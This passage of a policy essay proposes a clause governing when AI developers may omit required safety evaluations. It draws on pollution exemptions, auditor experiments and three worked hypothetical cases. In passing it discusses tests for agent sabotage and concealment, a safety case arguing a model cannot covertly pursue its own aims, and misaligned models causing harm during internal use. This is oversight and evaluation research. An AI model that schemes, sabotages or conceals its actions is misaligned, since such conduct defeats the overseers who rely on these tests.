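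No president had used this power before. ProPublica's *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (2026), which draws on at least 3,000 pages of emails, shows that a request needed little support to succeed. Scrubgrass Reclamation Company, whose power plant burns coal waste and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin, argued that keeping its compliance costs low was important for national security. It got its exemption 11 days later. By mid-July 2026, the administration had exempted about 200 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, according to a ProPublica update.

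Some companies openly based their requests on difficulty. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan objected that complying at its copper smelter would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and barely reduce emissions, and the president approved its request. His proclamations also stretched the legal test. He determined that, for plants that make coke, a fuel for steelmaking, the technology "does not exist in a commercially viable form" that would let them comply by the deadlines (quoted in a complaint published by the legal group Earthjustice, 2025). Equipment that exists but costs too much, or takes too long to install, could meet that description.

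There is little sign that anyone tested the claims. The EPA told ProPublica that it "played no role" in the decisions and forwarded the emails to the White House. The White House appears to have refused few requests. One exempted factory may not exist, and several utilities had already announced that they were installing the necessary controls. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), by an NRDC lawyer working on the lawsuits, adds that coal plants and sterilisers received exemptions even though their own emissions data showed they could comply.

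The lawyer represents one side, but the EPA's record on coke plants supports the criticism. In a notice quoted by NRDC, the agency said it did not believe that plants would face "significant immediate compliance challenges". Weeks later the president exempted the whole industry. *Trump admin flip-flops again on coke industry break* (Reilly, 2025) reported that the president's appointees at the agency had found such relief unnecessary.

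The White House says the rules required technologies that "don't exist outside the imagination of Biden's EPA bureaucrats". That may be true for some plants, but nobody can tell which ones from exemptions granted without a check.

Community and environmental groups have filed five lawsuits. Twelve groups brought the first in June 2025 over the coal plants, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump* records what happened to it. Judge Paul Friedman paused the case in September because the EPA was reconsidering the underlying rule, and in November he refused to lift the pause. The EPA finished weakening the rule in February 2026, which in effect made the exemptions permanent, and the case was on hold again in March. No court had decided whether the technology was available.

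The other four cases cover chemical plants, coke plants, sterilisers and plants that process taconite, a type of iron ore. In March 2026 a judge combined them to settle the legal questions they share. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in May, argues that courts can't review the president's decision at all. It notes that the president must report each exemption to Congress. It describes the power as a modest extension of time that "restricts the rights of no one", though people who breathe the emissions might dispute that.

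Lawyers were still arguing the point in August. If the government wins, companies will have little reason to fear that a court will examine their claims. Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026) reported in July that the president had exempted more petrochemical plants. In April two Democratic senators, Sheldon Whitehouse and Adam Schiff, introduced a bill that would require the president to get Congress's consent before granting such exemptions.

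### Evidence on auditors and published reasons

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers much better evidence that checks can change behaviour. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as a device manufacturer chooses a notified body. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year test of a different arrangement. The test covered 473 plants, of which 233 entered the new system, according to 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes.

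The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent agency then visited a random sample of plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

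Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. The new system made their reports more truthful and sharply reduced the share of plants falsely reported as compliant. The plants also reduced their pollution in response.

Because plants entered the new system at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the reform caused these changes. But the researchers introduced the parts of the reform together, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the new payment system from that of the repeat measurements. Repeating a pollution reading is also easier than checking a claim that a clinical study would be uninformative. A regulator could ask a second reviewer to judge the same file without seeing the first decision, but two experts can disagree honestly. The experiment supports paying reviewers independently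 and checking their work, though it doesn't show how many false exemption claims this would prevent.

The evidence on published reasons is weaker. Under Britain's "comply or explain" system, listed companies may depart from provisions of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which covers matters such as the make-up of the board and directors' pay, if they explain why. The Financial Reporting Council examined reporting by 100 companies and found that those departing from the code increasingly gave clear and specific explanations (FRC, 2025). The Accountant, reporting on another of the council's annual reviews, described explanations that often lacked clarity and many examples of boilerplate.

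These reviews describe how well companies explain themselves, but a clear explanation can be false. The reviews also don't compare similar companies with and without the duty to explain, so they can't show that the duty caused any improvement.

ECHA's follow-up figures support the narrower conclusion that most of the firms it checks eventually supply the missing information. They don't show whether checks make other firms more honest. The formula above predicts that checks should have this effect if firms know the risk and the penalties are large enough.

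### When refusing an exemption is the mistake

A regulator can accept fewer false claims by refusing more claims, but it will also refuse more honest ones. Suppose it receives 100 claims, of which 70 are honest and 30 are false, and each test costs €400,000. A lenient reviewer wrongly refuses two honest claims and accepts 12 false ones. A strict reviewer refuses 14 honest claims and accepts three false ones. The strict reviewer therefore requires nine more informative tests and 12 more useless ones, which cost €8.4 million in total. Considering only money, this is worthwhile if each additional informative test prevents harm worth more than about €933,000 on average. A study of a medicine that millions of people will take could reasonably be expected to prevent that much harm, but this is a lot to expect from a study of a wound rinse.

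This sum also omits the burden that useless tests place on their subjects, such as the animals used in the innocuity test and the patients who joined biosimilar trials that the FDA now considers unnecessary. Evidence requirements can outlast their usefulness, so a regulator can't treat every exemption request as an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

There is less evidence that strict exemption clauses drive products off the market, because the European Commission's warnings about device shortages don't isolate the effect of demanding clinical data. In banking, the charge for missing prices may have helped push banks towards the standard formulas, but banks also had other objections to the rules on internal models.

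Strictness can also discourage honesty. In a statement reproduced by CAalley, a website for Indian accountants, the FRC acknowledges that companies, investors and advisers have come to view departures from the governance code with suspicion. As a result, companies declare full compliance even where another approach would serve their shareholders better, and their reports reveal little about how they are run. Similarly, if a regulator treats every exemption as a sign of bad faith, firms might run a weak safety test to satisfy the rule instead of explaining why it is unsuitable and offering something better.

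Regulators hear much more about pointless studies they required than about necessary studies they waived. A manufacturer that pays for a pointless study knows what it cost and can complain to its trade association, while patients harmed by a danger that nobody tested for may never learn that a study was missing. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to which error is more common. A regulator could learn more by re-examining a random sample of both the claims it accepted and those it refused. When the FDA reviewed its early paediatric waivers, it looked only at those it had granted.

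## A clause for omitted AI evaluations, drafted and tested on three claims

The illustrative clause below adapts the better features of other industries' exemptions for use in AI model evaluations. It could go into a law or a developer's own safety framework. It assumes that someone has published a list of required evaluations. The time limits are guesses at what would be workable.

| | Text of the clause | Where the idea comes from |
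|---|---|---|
| 1 | A developer may omit a required evaluation only with a reviewer's prior approval. Removing, replacing or weakening an evaluation counts as omitting it. | Paediatric waivers; REACH |
| 2 | Inappropriateness: the developer must show that no plausible result would change the safety decision. | EU device rules |
| 3 | Impossibility: the developer must show that nobody could lawfully and ethically run the evaluation, for reasons outside its control. | REACH; the Animal Rule |
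| 4 | Difficulty: the developer must state the cost, the time needed and what it has tried. The reviewer may allow one deferral of up to 90 days, which any successor model inherits. A developer that misses the date must suspend the model until it has the result. | US paediatric deferrals; Japan's expiring approvals |
| 5 | On every ground, the developer must supply the best available substitute evidence. | REACH |
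| 6 | The developer must assume the highest level of dangerous capability that its evidence does not rule out, and apply the matching safeguards before using or releasing the model. | Basel capital charge |
| 7 | The regulator appoints and pays the reviewer, who must decide within 15 working days. If the reviewer is late, the developer may proceed under paragraph 6. | Gujarat's auditors |
| 8 | At release, the developer must publish the ground, its reasons and a summary of the substitute evidence. It must file any hazardous details with the regulator instead. | EU waiver list; California's redaction rules |
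| 9 | An exemption covers one model. It expires after six months, or sooner if a suitable evaluation appears. | EU code for AI; smaller companies' accounts |

Paragraph 4 gives developers some reason to be honest about difficulty, because those who admit it get extra time. A device manufacturer in Europe gets nothing for admitting it can't afford a study. Paragraph 6 covers all the evidence, not just the missing test, so a developer whose test really is uninformative can avoid the adverse default by supplying better evidence.

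Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want every audit report on an AI company to list what the auditor left out and why. Their examples of reasons are resource constraints, inapplicability and denial of access. The first two correspond to difficulty and inappropriateness, respectively. A developer that denies access has created the obstacle itself, so paragraph 3 would not excuse it.

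### A biology test that models have outgrown

Suppose a developer has given each of its models the same 400 questions on virology and laboratory work. Its last two models answered 388 and 394 correctly. It expects the next model to score about as well, so it asks to drop the test as inappropriate. It files the earlier models' results for every question. It also offers a memo from its own biologists as substitute evidence. They spent a week questioning the new model and think a novice would still struggle to make a weapon with its help.

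The reviewer first asks what the old scores mean. The critique *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* raises this question about OpenAI's o3. OpenAI noted that one biology test was close to saturation, and o3 matched or beat human experts on three others. The critique concludes that these results seem to suggest a dangerous capability and certainly don't rule one out.

The reviewer then asks whether all 400 questions have stopped being useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The study found that many biology tasks were no longer informative, but that a harder set still distinguished between models. Models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult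 tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks.

The developer's file shows the same thing. Both models answered the same 380 questions correctly, but on the other 20, which were the hardest, the older model got 8 right and the newer one got 14. That rise from 40% to 70% increased the overall score by only 1.5 percentage points. Twenty questions are too few to be confident about the size of the gain, which is a reason to write more hard questions.

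The reviewer lets the developer drop the 380 easy questions but requires it to keep the 20 hard ones and add others like them. The biologists' memo is too weak to rule out that the model can help a novice, so the developer must assume it can and install the filters designed for such a model.

The developer could later replace the memo with a study of novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tests whether beginners do better on computer-based biology tasks with models than with the internet alone. Such a study is closer to what the reviewer wants to know than another exam score, although success at a computer doesn't establish that someone could do the laboratory work.

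### An evaluator nobody could find

Another developer must let outsiders test whether its model can carry out cyberattacks. It keeps a public call open for 20 business days, the length in the EU code's example. Three organisations reply, but none takes the job. The developer claims impossibility and files the call, its emails with the three organisations and the results of its own tests.

The reviewer asks what terms the developer offered. The emails show that evaluators would have had five days with the model, through a connection that was shared with other testers and limited how many requests they could send. The developer also wanted a veto over publication. Two organisations declined because of these terms, and the third had no staff free for two months.

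Such terms may not be unusual. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting days instead of weeks for their work, and that usage caps on shared connections prevented thorough evaluations. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on a company's "good side" because access is voluntary. Testers in that position may hesitate to complain about poor access, so a reviewer should ask for the terms even when nobody has objected.

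Longer access is feasible. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, recorded that OpenAI gave an outside evaluator two to three weeks of continuous access before releasing GPT-5. The developer would find it hard to justify five days on a shared connection by citing the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, which says companies may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

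The reviewer should also check whether the fee covers the work. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. If a test needed ten, the evaluator would spend $500,000 to $1 million before testing began.

The claim of impossibility fails because two organisations refused over the developer's own terms and the third can do the work later. The reviewer treats the evaluation as difficult and allows a 90-day deferral, provided the developer offers four weeks of dedicated access, an adequate fee and no veto. A test that required a volunteer to build a working biological weapon would have met paragraph 3, whatever the developer offered.

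As substitute evidence, the reviewer asks for an outside review of the developer's methods, one of three kinds of external work that OpenAI describes. The other two are independent evaluations and having subject experts try the model on real tasks. A methods review requires less access than a new evaluation and can reveal that the developer's own tests were too easy, but it can't show what a better test would have found. Until the evaluator reports, the developer must apply the safeguards for the highest level of cyber capability that hasn't been ruled out.

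### A month-long test and a launch date

A third company has built an agent that can work unattended for weeks. One required evaluation runs the agent for 30 days in a simulated business while testers look for sabotage and concealment. The launch is 12 days away. The company asks to omit the test as inappropriate, because it found nothing serious in 200 two-day runs. It files those results, its launch plan and an estimate that the long test would cost $3 million in computing power.

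annawang (2026) argues in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that as models become more capable, they start to show problems that are harder to bring out in a short test, such as those involving memory, long tasks or large groups of agents. For example, an agent on its twentieth day may be acting on notes it wrote on its third, which a two-day run would miss. A longer run could therefore change the safety decision, so the claim that it is inappropriate fails.

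The reviewer also wants to know why the test hasn't started. The launch plan shows that the company set aside a month for it, then gave up that month when a competitor announced a release. The reason is difficulty, and the company could have said so from the start. Delay is expensive, but developers sometimes accept it. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed a frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and its chief executive said he might postpone it further (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A smaller company might find six weeks much harder to afford, which is why companies are asked for the cost in paragraph 4.

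The reviewer allows a deferral of 45 days, enough for the 30-day run and two weeks of analysis. In the meantime, the company must assume that the agent is unsafe on long tasks. It can launch on the planned date if it stops the agent after two days and clears the agent's memory, so that customers can't join short tasks into a long one. If the company has no result after 45 days, it must suspend the agent for short tasks too.

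The two-day limit also applies to the company's own staff. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model could already do damage during training or internal tests (quoted by Axios).

### Short release cycles

Medicines regulators have much longer to consider a waiver than an AI regulator would. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers may update AI systems far more often than firms in other regulated industries update their products, and that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

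*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an idea of how long a careful review takes. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In this one, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Working full time, they might have needed about three weeks, which matches the deadline of 15 working days in paragraph 7. An exemption claim is usually narrower than a whole safety case, so the deadline is tight but plausible.

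*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on the use of safety cases for AI, notes that engineers in older industries maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until its retirement. If AI developers did the same, the reviewer of a new exemption could concentrate on what had changed rather than start from nothing.

annawang suggests another way to make time. A developer would have to wait a fixed period, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90, before using a new model internally for anything except safety testing. It would first send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, so that it couldn't test one version and use another. In an emergency, the auditor could release a named version early, for instance to counter a harmful model. A reviewer could consider exemption claims during the wait.

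The objection is still partly right. A three-week review will miss things that a three-month review would catch, and developers will sometimes replace a model before its deferred test is due. Paragraph 4 passes the deadline to the successor model because a company could otherwise avoid every deferred test by releasing models quickly enough.

### Hazardous details

A full explanation of an exemption could help someone cause harm. If a developer wrote that its model fails at only one step in making a pathogen, a reader would know which step to get help with elsewhere.

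Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary of each audit, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair, and giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators. California already uses confidential filing for another purpose. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to PolicyRisk. An analysis by the California Legislature describes these summaries as confidential.

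Developers can also describe a sensitive test without revealing its contents. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a model under Meta's framework, describes one category as private evaluations of workflows that map directly to harmful biological agents. Readers can use that description to notice if a later report leaves the category out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests so that outsiders can interpret the results. A short version of that standard could cover omitted tests.

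When reasons are filed confidentially, competitors and independent researchers can't see or challenge them. For the most dangerous subjects, the clause relies on the reviewer and the regulator being competent.

### Too few reviewers

An article in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act, one of the federal bills, concedes that most frontier AI safety expertise is inside the companies that build the models. Many outside experts also have a financial interest. Brundage and colleagues note that many people in the field own shares in AI companies, and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

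To increase the supply, they propose an accreditation programme with several levels and special qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. Academics could train for it and work on audits part time. An oversight body like the one that supervises American financial auditors would inspect the work and could withdraw accreditation.

Demand for AI evaluation is already rising. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the law takes effect in two stages, with most provisions starting in January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, concludes that California will also need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Huo (2026) reports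 in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

The clause would worsen the shortage of experts at first. Those best able to judge whether a cyberattack test is informative could often run one themselves, so time they spend reviewing claims is time taken from evaluations. Embedding evaluators in the companies would help, because they would already know the model when a claim arrived. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei includes embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation. Even so, a new regulator would probably have to limit prior approval to the most serious risks, such as biological weapons, and check a random sample of the other claims afterwards.

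### Harmless models

An adverse default will sometimes impose strict safeguards on a model that doesn't need them. Often these safeguards wouldn't stop the model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as highly capable in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI released them with safeguards adapted to each model.

The default is much harsher when the matching safeguards don't exist. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at its "Critical" level, and under paragraph 6 a developer that couldn't rule out that level would have to stop even if the model was harmless. A small company might be unable to build safeguards that a large one already has. The clause would delay some useful models, and filters would block some legitimate requests from biologists.

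Two limits would reduce the damage. annawang's proposal exempts models below an absolute capability threshold from the wait, and the same exemption could apply here. A developer could also rely on tests of a nearly identical model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-science research model built from GPT-5.5, omits results outside biology because the two models had comparable capabilities in other fields. A reviewer could accept that reason quickly if the developer supplied a few comparison tests.

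If the default were removed altogether, the regulator would have to prove that a model was dangerous, and would need evidence the developer had chosen not to collect. Anthropic's leaked draft bill drew criticism for leaning in that direction. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

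### Changing the test instead

A developer that expects a refusal can avoid making a claim by shortening a test, replacing it with an easier one or rewriting its framework so that the test is no longer required. Anthropic's February 2026 policy put less weight on fixed capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of one of its system cards. There may be good scientific reasons for that change, but it also leaves fewer specific tests whose omission someone could notice.

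Paragraph 1 covers the simplest version by counting a removed or weakened test as an omission. To apply this, the reviewer needs a record of the original test. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the evaluator writes down the questions, measurements and standard for success before seeing any results. They also want auditors to be free to choose their own measurements. annawang would penalise a developer that wrongly claims a model falls outside the rules.

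None of this helps if a test never reaches the list. Google DeepMind's safety case assumed that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm, so its tests focused on stealth and on whether the model understood its own situation. The outside reviewers challenged that assumption by citing two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software change sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. If the reviewers are right, the safety case also needed tests of what a model could do through a single approved change, but DeepMind didn't have to claim an exemption from them because its theory of the risk had left them out.

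The reviewers also found that the safety case didn't define "severe harm", so they supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. A developer that chooses the definition can shorten the list of tests further.

This objection succeeds in a voluntary framework, because the developer writes the list and can also amend the clause. A law could have the regulator write the list and let reviewers add tests when they find a route to harm that the developer has missed. The regulator would then need to understand the risks at least as well as the companies do, but most people who understand them currently work for the companies.
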